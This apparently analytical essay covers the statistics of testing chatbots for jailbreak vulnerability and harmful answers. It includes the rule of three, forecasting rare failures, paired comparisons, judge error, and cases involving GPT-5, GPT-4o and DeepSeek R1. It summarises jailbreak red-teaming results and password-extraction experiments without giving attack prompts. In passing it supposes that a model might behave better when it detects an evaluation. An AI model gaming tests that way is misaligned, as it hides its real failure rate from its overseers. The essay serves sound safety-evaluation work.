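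The database's entry lists NBC's article as its only report, with no later retest. Outsiders can't easily run one because they don't have the exact wording, but NBC or OpenAI could do so with little effort. If GPT-5-mini now refused the same questions 20 times in a row, something would almost certainly have changed, although the change might affect only that one jailbreak.

### When no failures is stronger evidence than one

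Kaur applies the same reasoning to the public collections of harmful requests that developers and researchers use as tests. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, its failure rate is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, with 95 percent confidence. The largest of the eight collections Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and passing all of them lowers the limit to 0.14 percent, or one in 701. These limits apply only to prompts like those in the test.

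A test with a few hundred prompts can easily miss rare failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 tries passes all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73 percent of the time and passes AdvBench 59 percent of the time. To reduce the chance of a false pass to 5 percent, a tester would need about 3,000 prompts. For a model that fails once in 100 tries, 299 are enough.

Whether a clean test is strong evidence therefore depends on the failure rate being tested for. Kaur shows this by asking how well a result distinguishes a given failure rate from a rate half as high, the sort of improvement developers often claim. The table gives Kaur's figures for a 520-prompt test as odds.

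| Failure rates compared | If the test finds no failures | If the test finds one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent or 0.5 percent | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 7 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5 percent or 0.25 percent | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01 percent or 0.005 percent | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

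At a 1 percent failure rate, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding none is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. If we are instead comparing two rates near 0.01 percent, one twice the other, we would expect no failures at either, so finding none is almost no evidence about which is right. A single failure would be more informative, but it would favour the higher rate by at most two to one.

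The point at which the two results are equally strong has a simple formula. Let *p* be the higher rate and *p*/2 the lower. When *p* is small, no failures in *n* tries favours the lower rate by a factor of about e^(*np*/2). One failure is twice as likely per try at the higher rate, but the other *n* − 1 tries without a failure still favour the lower rate, so overall it favours the higher rate by about 2/e^(*np*/2). The two factors are equal when e^(*np*) = 2, which gives

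*p* = ln 2 / *n* ≈ 0.69/*n*

For 520 prompts, this *crossing rate* is 0.133 percent, or about one in 750. A clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure above this rate and weaker evidence below it. A larger test lowers the crossing rate, to about seven in a million for 100,000 prompts.

All of this concerns how often a model fails, not whether it can fail at all.

Kaur finds that a practical test can't give useful evidence of safety when failures are rare enough. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts and want a clean result to favour the lower of two failure rates by at least two to one, the higher rate has to be above about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that failures such as helping with biological weapons are rarer than this, because nobody has good measurements. If they are, developers will need another kind of evidence to show that a model is safe.

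### What counts as one try

The rule of three needs *n* independent tries, and testers often have fewer than they think, partly because prompts resemble each other. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 153 unrelated prompts. The upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures would then be roughly 2 percent instead of 0.57 percent. Kaur calls this correction an approximation, but similarity between prompts always makes it easier to get a clean result by luck.

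Trials are harder to count when people look for jailbreaks by hand. An expert who adapts each prompt to the last reply has run only one trial, because all her prompts share the same skill, ideas and blind spots. If she never thinks of the approach that would work, she will miss it however many prompts she sends. Multiplying the chances of failure as if the prompts were independent would therefore make her lack of success look like much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

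Anthropic reported that bug-bounty participants spent over 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but those hours are not independent tries. If 20 people had each worked alone for 50 hours, the sample size would be 20, and the upper limit on the chance that another such person would succeed would be 13.9 percent.

An expert search that finds nothing can be as informative as thousands of prompts. Kaur gives an invented example of a search that finds a jailbreak in 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold, because the search finds nothing in 90 percent of acceptable models and 10 percent of unsafe ones. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 answers without a failure to raise the odds ninefold that a model's failure rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1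 percent.

Finding nothing can be weak evidence that a model is acceptable, even if the search usually succeeds on unsafe models. If a search found a jailbreak in 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, finding nothing would shift the odds toward acceptable by a factor of only 1.5. Finding nothing in five such searches would be weaker evidence than finding nothing in one search of the better kind.

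To judge how much a null result shows, a tester has to know how often the search succeeds on a model that has the weakness. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a reference model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour, and reports that almost no developers publish their success rate on one. NBC's vulnerable models were a rough positive control. Even a good control can mislead if the model under test behaves better when it detects an evaluation, because the search would then find fewer failures than the control suggests.

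### Forecasting failures the test did not find

If a test only counts failures, the limits it puts on the failure rate may be useless in practice. Companies answer billions of requests, so even a failure rate of one in a million would produce thousands of failures, and no affordable test could rule it out. But a refusal can provide more information than the count includes, because some refusals are much closer to failures than others.

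Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this information to predict failures that a small test had not found. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular harmful text. A request that gets a refusal every time in ten tries might still have a probability of one in 1,000. The forecast then has three steps:

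1. Convert each probability *q* to a score, −log(−log *q*), which rises with *q*.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and plot them against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line.
3. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one request in 100,000, and read off the score.

The forecast uses perhaps 1,000 requests to estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 would be. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

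The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results of 10,000 to 90,000. For the probability of the worst request, 72 percent of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The share was 86 percent when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

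These forecasts use the model's own probabilities, so they don't break Kaur's limit, which applies to tests that count failures under a fixed rule. They rely on the strong assumption that requests in the test and in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model, and say they did not study this.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses how much computation it takes to measure small probabilities. It first shows how much a single try can miss. Five models were given StrongREJECT's 313 requests without any jailbreak, and each model generated 10,000 answers to each request. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo 3 7B,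 the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

Some of that rise may come from errors by the judge, which was a program. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of perfectly safe requests would get at least one flag in 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

One method uses a copy of the model, altered to give harmful answers more often. Researchers sample answers from the copy, then weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model is to give it. They estimated a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, and their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires the model's parameters, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on GPT-5.

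They also forecast the worst-case risk on requests they had held back, and the forecasts were accurate. This was an easy test, however, because the held-back set was only a little more than twice the size of the set they forecast from, and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got a much worse result on real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of conversations and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

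They trace such errors partly to rare kinds of input. In a second experiment, they told a model to keep a password secret and sent it prompts meant to extract the password. Only 0.32 percent of the prompts were of an especially effective kind. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the straight line through its highest scores described only the ordinary prompts. If a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare behaviour from the common inputs.

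Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. They tested the method on models of at most 8 billion parameters, and only someone who can retrain the model can use it.

An outside tester with ordinary access can still do part of what Jones and colleagues did by repeating each refused request many times. If NBC had sent GPT-5 each of its questions 100 times, it might have learned whether the model was close to complying, but nothing about how GPT-5 responds to NeuralTrust's method, because the test included nothing like it.

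## What it takes to say one model is worse than another

NBC News had good grounds for reporting that its jailbreak worked less often on GPT-5 than on GPT-5-mini, because the gap was large enough for 20 tests to show it. Most published comparisons rest on smaller gaps. Testers also often measure the two models in slightly different ways, which a larger sample can't correct for.

### Two conditions for a comparison

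Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a difference between two attack success rates meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* requires the two rates to be meant to estimate the same kind of quantity, so that comparing those quantities would make sense even if testers knew both exactly. *Measurement validity* requires each measured rate to be a sound estimate of the quantity it is meant to estimate.

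In medicine, an incoherent comparison is easy to see. If researchers compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one, nobody would accept that the new one was better, however many patients they had followed.

Huang and colleagues made much the same mistake when they compared two jailbreaking methods. They scored their own method on the most promising of 392 answers and the established one on a single answer. The established method builds its attack over 500 steps, and Huang and colleagues used only the attack from the last step. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test would take 392 of the attacks produced along the way and count a success if any of them worked.

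Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a study of 17 jailbreaking methods. The study gave each method about 50 tries at a request but gave the plain request, its baseline, only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method scored 88 percent, plus or minus 4 points, and most scored below 60. The plain requests reached 83 percent when Chouldechova and colleagues gave them 50 tries too. The judges that scored the two sets of results were not identical, but repeating the plain request seems to have worked better than most of the methods.

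Two tests can also give opposite results for one model because they measure different things. Microsoft compared GPT-5 with earlier OpenAI models under several kinds of attack, including attempts to generate malware and automate fraud, and concluded that its safety profile was among the strongest of OpenAI's models. CyberScoop reported that the security firm SPLX, which used its own attacks and a wider group of models, found GPT-5 "far behind" other models and on a par with some open-source ones. Both could be right, and neither result shows that GPT-5 is safer or less safe in general.

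Readers can check whether a comparison is coherent only if they know how the testers computed each rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions are often ambiguous, and that the comparison usually can't be repaired afterwards unless the testers kept detailed records.

### Judges that err differently on each model

A coherent comparison can still go wrong if the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two models' answers. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail exactly half the time and the judge is right about 80 percent of the outputs from each, but its labels give a failure rate of 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other.

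Only one pair of error rates for each model fits these figures. The table works them out for 100 outputs from each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are really harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful outputs that the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless outputs that the judge flags by mistake | 8 | 15 |
| Failures reported | 46 | 60 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

The judge misses more of A's failures and raises more false alarms about B, and these errors account for the entire 14-point gap. Even so, the gap would be just about significant at the 5 percent level in a standard test on these 200 outputs. With 1,000 outputs from each model, it would be highly significant, but it would still be wrong to conclude that B is worse than A.

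Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one using fixed rules and one using GPT-4, often mistook a safe way of answering peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made the same mistake on other models. Another study found that models which wrote longer answers had different success rates, perhaps partly because judges' error rates change with the length of the text. Language models used as judges may also favour their own output.

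Testers should therefore report the judge's accuracy separately for each model, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Overall accuracy isn't enough, since it was 80 percent for both models in the example. In a small test, people can read every answer, but they make mistakes too, and they may expect one model to be worse. Hiding which model wrote each answer helps, although a distinctive style can reveal the model.

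### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in *The Illusion of AI Safety*, a report published in October 2025. According to Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, the Center sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. It counted 63 of GPT-5's answers as harmful (53 percent) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43 percent). These figures imply that it counted one answer per prompt from each model. Neither Quinn nor Landymore reports who judged the answers or by what rules.

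Landymore concluded that GPT-5 was "demonstrably a step backwards" in safety. If we treat the answers as two separate samples of 120, the gap between the two models has a *p-value* of about 0.16, meaning that roughly one such test in six would show a gap at least this large even if the models had the same failure rate. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this gap is not significant.

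The best single estimate is that GPT-5 was about 9 points worse on requests like these, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 points better to 22 points worse. The test was too small to rule out no difference, but that is not evidence that the models are equally safe.

The Center gave both models the same prompts, though, and treating the answers as separate samples ignores that pairing. Only the prompts on which the models differed help show which is worse. If the models were equally harmful, each of those prompts would be as likely to draw the harmful answer from one model as from the other, like a coin toss, so we can calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be. This is *McNemar's test*.

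GPT-5 gave 11 more harmful answers than GPT-4o in total, so the number of prompts that only GPT-5 failed must be 11 higher than the number that only GPT-4o failed. The totals do not show how many prompts the models differed on. The table gives some possibilities.

| Prompts on which the models differed | Only GPT-5 harmful | Only GPT-4o harmful | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
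| 25 | 18 | 7 | 0.043 |
| 27 | 19 | 8 | 0.052 |
| 61 | 36 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 115 | 63 | 52 | 0.35 |

The result is significant at the 5 percent level if the models differed on 25 or fewer of the 120 prompts. If their answers were unrelated, they would differ on about 60. Two models from the same company probably do badly on many of the same prompts, so the real number is likely to be lower than 60, but it could easily be 20 or 40. Someone with the Center's records could quickly check the number.

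Landymore describes several prompts that GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 answered, including a request for a fictionalised suicide note. Only GPT-5 failed on these prompts. To compare the models, readers would also need to know how many prompts GPT-4o answered and GPT-5 refused.

### The same model in two tests

An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate shows how much a result can depend on the set-up. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and wrote 20 prompts for each. They then repeated every prompt 20 times through the API, which produced 1,200 answers. Education Week (2025) reported that 638 of them, or 53 percent, were harmful. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to a footnote in the Center's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

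GPT-4o scored 53 percent in August and 43 percent in October. That difference is about as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the October test, where GPT-5 scored 53 percent. Comparing GPT-5's October score with GPT-4o's August score would show no difference between the models. The two tests used different numbers of prompts and may have used different judging rules, so they don't estimate the same quantity. Only the October test put both models through the same procedure.

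Unlike the October design, the August design repeated each prompt, which averages out chance differences in how two models answer. If the Center had run its 120 prompts 20 times on each model, the margin of error for the difference on those prompts would have been less than 3 points, compared with about 13 for a single run. That would almost certainly have shown whether GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on those prompts, though not on others.

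Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a further study, which it attributes to the "Center for Countering Digital Harm". In November 2026, researchers posing as children judged 41 percent of ChatGPT's responses harmful, and 82 percent when they used simple ways to get around the safeguards. We can't tell from the drop from 53 to 41 percent whether ChatGPT improved, because this test also covered other behaviour, such as whether ChatGPT notified parents and whether it encouraged emotional dependence.

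### Follow-up offers, warnings and OpenAI's reply

The Center's October report also included a much larger gap. GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99 percent of cases, and GPT-4o in 9 percent. These must be shares of all 120 answers (119 and 11), because no whole number out of 63 harmful answers rounds to 99 percent. Chance can't explain a gap of 108 answers, so GPT-5 did invite more follow-up if the judges applied the same rule to both models.

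This alone doesn't show that GPT-5 is less safe. An offer of further help could be dangerous after advice on hiding an eating disorder but useful after a suggestion to call a crisis line, and a count of all follow-up offers includes both kinds. In the August test, 47 percent of GPT-4o's harmful answers had follow-ups that encouraged further harm. That is about 300 answers, or a quarter of all 1,200, far more than 9 percent. Either the prompts or the definition of encouragement probably changed.

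The count of harmful answers may also depend on how the judges treated GPT-5's style. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give what it called *safe completions*, answers that help as far as possible within safety limits, where earlier models would have refused. Quinn reports that the Center criticized GPT-5 for often putting warnings right beside the risky content. Partial answers with warnings are harder to judge than refusals, and people can reasonably disagree about them. If GPT-5's true rate were the same as GPT-4o's, the judges would have had to wrongly count 11 of its 68 harmless answers (16 percent) as harmful to produce the whole gap. That is plausible if they were strict about partial answers, but they may equally have judged every answer correctly.

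According to Landymore, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect changes made in early October, including an updated GPT-5, automatic routing to safer models and parental controls. OpenAI also said that the Center had used the API rather than ChatGPT, which has more safeguards.

Neither point challenges the counts, but both limit which systems the comparison covers. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) summarises the Center's claim as being about GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT". A test through the API can't establish that, because ChatGPT's extra safeguards might shrink the gap, close it or leave it unchanged. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy avoids this problem by auditing the API and the app separately.

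It is also unclear which GPT-5 the Center tested. In its system card, OpenAI compares the fast version, gpt-5-main, with GPT-4o, and compares gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, with an older reasoning model, o3. Developers who request plain "GPT-5" from the API get the reasoning version. If the Center did this, it compared GPT-4o with a reasoning model instead of gpt-5-main, which OpenAI presents as GPT-4o's successor.

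OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* supports the claim that the model improved, at least in OpenAI's own tests. In a jailbreak test, the share of unsafe answers fell between the August and October versions in all four categories tested. For requests about non-violent crime, it fell from 7.4 to 4.3 percent. But none of the four categories was self-harm, and language models judged the answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about the Center's prompts.

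### DeepSeek R1 against its rivals

Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 compared more models and found larger gaps. The models are long out of date, but the test still shows what 50 prompts can and can't distinguish. The automatic attack succeeded on all 50 prompts with R1. In Cisco's published chart, it succeeded on 48 prompts (96 percent) with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 13 (26 percent) with OpenAI's o1-preview.

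This time the totals are enough for a paired test, provided that every model got the same 50 prompts. R1 failed on all of them, so it differed from any other model only on the prompts that model blocked, and Llama blocked two. If R1 and Llama were equally vulnerable, both differences would go against R1 a quarter of the time and against Llama a quarter of the time. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.5, and the difference between the two models is not statistically significant.

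o1-preview blocked 37 prompts that R1 did not. The chance that 37 coin tosses all come up the same way is about one in 70 billion. Between these extremes, a model would have had to block at least 6 of the 50 prompts for the test to distinguish it from R1 at the 5 percent level.

Cisco wrote that the other leading models showed "at least partial resistance". For Llama, the evidence is that it resisted two prompts. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the chart showed Llama and GPT-4o doing little better than R1. If Llama's true attack success rate was 96 percent and R1's was 100, a test with 200 prompts would have detected the difference about four times in five.

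Statistics can't show whether the attack was equally strong against each model. Cisco counted a success whenever its program found a jailbreak for a prompt. The program is related to an earlier one that tries many variations, so the result depends on how many tries it was allowed. Cisco's post doesn't give the number of tries for each model.

A modest difference in the number of tries can't explain the gap between R1 and o1-preview. If every try had the same chance of success against both models, R1 would have needed about nine times as many tries as o1-preview to reach even 93 percent, the bottom of its confidence interval. Nothing in the post suggests such a difference. The attack may also have happened to suit R1. Cisco says it adapted its approach to reasoning models, which include o1-preview, but an attacker who worked specifically on o1-preview might have found a better attack. The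 finding that R1 was much easier to break with this attack is solid, but it is less certain how the models would have ranked against the best attack on each.

### From a difference to its cause

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results), self-checking through step-by-step reasoning, and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one).

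This is a causal claim, and a comparison of finished models can't support it. R1 and o1-preview came from different companies, which used different data and probably put different amounts of effort into safety training. Any of these differences could explain the gap. One commenter suggested that DeepSeek may have put little work into safety controls, which would produce the same result whatever the training method.

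Cisco's own results also fit its explanation badly. o1-preview, also a reasoning model, resisted the attack far better than R1, and Llama, which was not a reasoning model, did about as badly as R1. Distillation is an even less likely cause if Cisco tested the full-size R1. By Cisco's own account, DeepSeek used distillation to make smaller models from the large one, so it can't have affected the large one. Cisco's post does not specify which size it tested.

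To test the claim, someone would have to compare models that differ only in the training method. DeepSeek made this easier by releasing R1-Zero, which it reportedly trained by reinforcement learning alone, alongside R1, which it refined with supervised learning. A tester could run the same attack on both and on the base model they were built from. If the base model with ordinary safety training resisted the attack and the version with added reinforcement learning did not, the training method would be a plausible cause.

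The Center made a similar inference about GPT-5. According to MLex, the Center's report claimed that safe completions were less effective at preventing unsafe output than the older system of refusals. But GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. The Center also accused OpenAI of trading safety for user retention. Even a perfect measurement of the safety gap between the two models would be weak evidence of that motive, because a company could produce the same gap by mistake.

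Causal claims affect what people do next. If reinforcement learning had weakened R1's safeguards, every developer using that technique would have reason to worry, whereas if DeepSeek had only neglected safety training, it could fix the problem by doing more.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

The size of test needed depends on the gap and on how rare the failures are. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, the number of prompts that each model needs is approximately

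*n* ≈ 6.18 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 6.18 gives a power of 80 percent, with a 5 percent chance of declaring the second model better when the two are equal. The table applies the formula to a model that fails half as often as its predecessor.

| Failure rates compared | Prompts needed for each model |
|---|---|
| 50 or 25 percent | about 45 |
| 10 or 5 percent | about 340 |
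| 1 or 0.5 percent | about 3,700 |
| 0.1 or 0.05 percent | about 37,000 |

According to Kaur, detecting the halving of a 1 percent rate takes 3,679 prompts, or 4,670 if the test must also allow for the second model being worse. Public collections are far smaller. Kaur estimates that HarmBench's 400 prompts would detect this improvement only 19 percent of the time, and AdvBench's 520 only 23 percent.

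About 300 prompts without a failure can show that a single model's failure rate is below 1 percent. Detecting a difference of half a percentage point between two models takes about twelve times as many prompts for each, because both rates are uncertain and the difference is small. A developer might therefore have good evidence that its new model fails on fewer than 1 percent of requests, but very little evidence that it fails less often than the old one.

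The Center's test was too small by the same standard. If the true rates were the measured 53 and 43 percent and the answers were separate samples, the test would have needed about 360 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

Larger outside tests face the same limits. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* describes a benchmark in which Tech Against Terrorism put 627 questions to AI models and ranked 134 of them. With 627 questions, a tester can reliably distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of about 3 percent, but not from one of 2 percent. The group reported that 41 models gave four or more answers that terrorists could use without further information. A model that would give three or four such answers on average has a roughly even chance of reaching four in any one test. The ranking can separate models that refuse almost everything from those that answer freely,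 but the order of models ranked close together in the middle is probably unreliable.

### Designs that make small tests useful

Testers can learn much more from a small test by giving both models the same prompts. The formula above is for separate samples. With paired prompts, the number needed depends on how often the models differ. For a gap of the size the Center found, testers would need about 140 prompts instead of 360 if the models differed on a fifth of them. Pairing also helps when failures are rare. If a new model halved a 1 percent failure rate and never failed on a prompt that the old one passed, testers would need about 1,300 prompts instead of 3,700.

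Both models should also have the same settings, number of tries and rule for counting a success. If this is impossible, for example because one model is available only behind its developer's filters, the tester can say that she is comparing two products. She should run each prompt several times, so that a difference on one prompt reflects how the models usually behave.

Above all, testers should publish the results prompt by prompt. For the Center, this would have meant a file with 120 lines and two verdicts on each. Readers could then have counted the prompts on which the models differed and run the paired test themselves. They could also have removed any prompts they thought harmless to answer and checked whether the gap remained. If the file had included the answers, another judge could have scored them and checked whether the original judges had treated the two models alike. Testers can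 leave out dangerous text and still publish the verdicts.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page publishes 81 models' responses to each of the 400 HarmBench prompts, so anyone can make a paired comparison of any two models. The responses come from a leaderboard that sends each request directly and judges the responses with its own program. The original HarmBench evaluation used 16 attack methods and a different judge. Scores from the two are therefore not comparable with each other or with Cisco's, although all three use HarmBench prompts.

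A dataset with 81 models contains 3,240 possible pairs. If all the models were equally safe, testing every pair at the 5 percent level would still produce up to about 160 significant differences, so someone who searches the data for a striking contrast will find one. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing the pair before looking at the results or by requiring a much smaller p-value.

Publishing the prompts also lets developers train on them, after which a good score may mean little. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its prompts private for this reason. It clearly defines the rate it estimates, the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, and covers 54 models. In November 2026 it put that rate at 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on requests for help with chemical weapons. By the formula for separate samples,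 detecting a gap of that size reliably takes about 230 independent attempts on each model. A tester who keeps prompts private can still number them and publish each model's verdicts by number, which would let outsiders run a paired test without seeing the prompts.

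## When it matters that a failure can happen, and when it matters how often

Some decisions need neither a rate nor a ranking. If one method gets a chatbot to give workable instructions for a nerve agent, the developer has no reason to wait for a test of 3,700 prompts before acting. But if a chatbot sometimes answers distressed users badly, the developer can learn very little about the size of the problem from a single bad answer.

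### When one failure is enough

The argument that a single failure justifies action has three premises:

1. The harm would be severe.
2. People who want the output will search for a way to get it, and share what they find.
3. The output would help them cause the harm.

If all three are true, the failure rate on ordinary prompts doesn't matter. Suppose 200 people would use a chatbot to plan a mass poisoning, and a published jailbreak works for all of them. Suppose the answers raise each person's chance of killing 5,000 people by one in 10,000. The expected number of extra deaths is 200 × 0.0001 × 5,000, or 100. The failure rate on direct requests isn't part of this calculation, so cutting it from 3 percent to 0.3 percent wouldn't reduce the expected deaths.

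Much of what safeguards block is far less severe than this. A verified answer about defrauding a bank is a failure, but one fraudster can do only limited damage, so how often such answers help fraudsters matters again. Cyberattacks are harder to classify. In June 2026 the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance warned that AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence within months, but Satter (2026) noted in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* that the statement gave few details.

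There is some evidence that dangerous people search for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, relay reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and both writers want developers to set up better channels for reporting jailbreaks.

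A developer that hosts its own model can make the search harder by watching for suspicious requests and closing accounts. Suppose each try has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and each failed try has a one in 50 chance of getting the account banned. An attacker needs about 1,000 tries on average, and about 21 accounts to make them. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires a new phone number and payment card. An attacker who is given a jailbreak that works the first time avoids nearly all of it.

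Sharing has a drawback for attackers, though, because the developer can read a public post too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. The most widely shared methods therefore probably stop working soonest, which gives an attacker who wants to keep using a method a reason to keep it secret or sell it to a few people.

All this assumes that the developer hears about the method and acts on it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

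None of these defences works on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that whoever runs a copy can switch off the additional monitoring.

Quick tests give the least support to the premise that the output would help. The Institute found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus when they used leading AI models as when they used the internet alone (95 percent interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 34 percent of the AI group would have. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, but this is evidence that models can help beyond what a search engine provides.

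For other outputs the gain is close to zero. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. As in Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if existing tools can do the same. For instance, an attacker who wants to flood a website with traffic can already buy that service on the black market.

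If this baseline counts other companies' chatbots as existing tools, two developers whose models give the same dangerous answer can each point to the other's model and call their own failure harmless. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* describes the same problem from the attacker's side, since an attacker refused by one company can try the next. Withdrawing only one of the two models would therefore achieve little, but fixing both could achieve a lot.

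How much evidence a response needs also depends on how disruptive it is. Blocking one method causes little disruption, so one verified failure with a severe output is enough to justify it. Taking a product away from everyone, as the US order on Claude Fable 5 in effect did, requires good evidence that the output would help an attacker and that less disruptive measures would not work.

### Harm to ordinary users

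Someone who asks a chatbot about suicide is usually not trying to defeat a safeguard. She is also one of many. In a UK AI Security Institute survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. The expected number of bad answers is

people × exposures × failure rate

Here *people* is the number of users who raise the subject in a given period, *exposures* is the number of times each user raises it, and *failure rate* is the fraction of those times that the answer is bad.

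For the first term, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, from 27 October 2025, estimates that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder put the number at about 1.2 million people a week.

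OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. Assuming the average user sent 20 messages a week, that makes 8 million such messages a week, or nearly seven for each of the 1.2 million people. Seven is probably too many, because some of the messages came from people whose signs were only implicit. The table therefore gives results for one exposure per person and for all 8 million messages.

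| Assumed failure rate | Bad answers a week, one exposure per person | Bad answers a week, 8 million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 120 | 800 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,200 | 8,000 |
| 1 percent | 12,000 | 80,000 |
| 9 percent | 108,000 | 720,000 |

The 9 percent comes from a test that OpenAI ran on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automatic judge found that the new version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. Some of the answers that fell short of the standards may also have been clumsy rather than dangerous.

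OpenAI also estimated that its recent changes had cut substandard answers about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, but it did not publish the rate before or after. If the earlier rate was 1 percent, about 7,800 fewer people a week would get a substandard answer, assuming each person receives one answer on these subjects. If it was 0.01 percent, the reduction would be 78 people a week.

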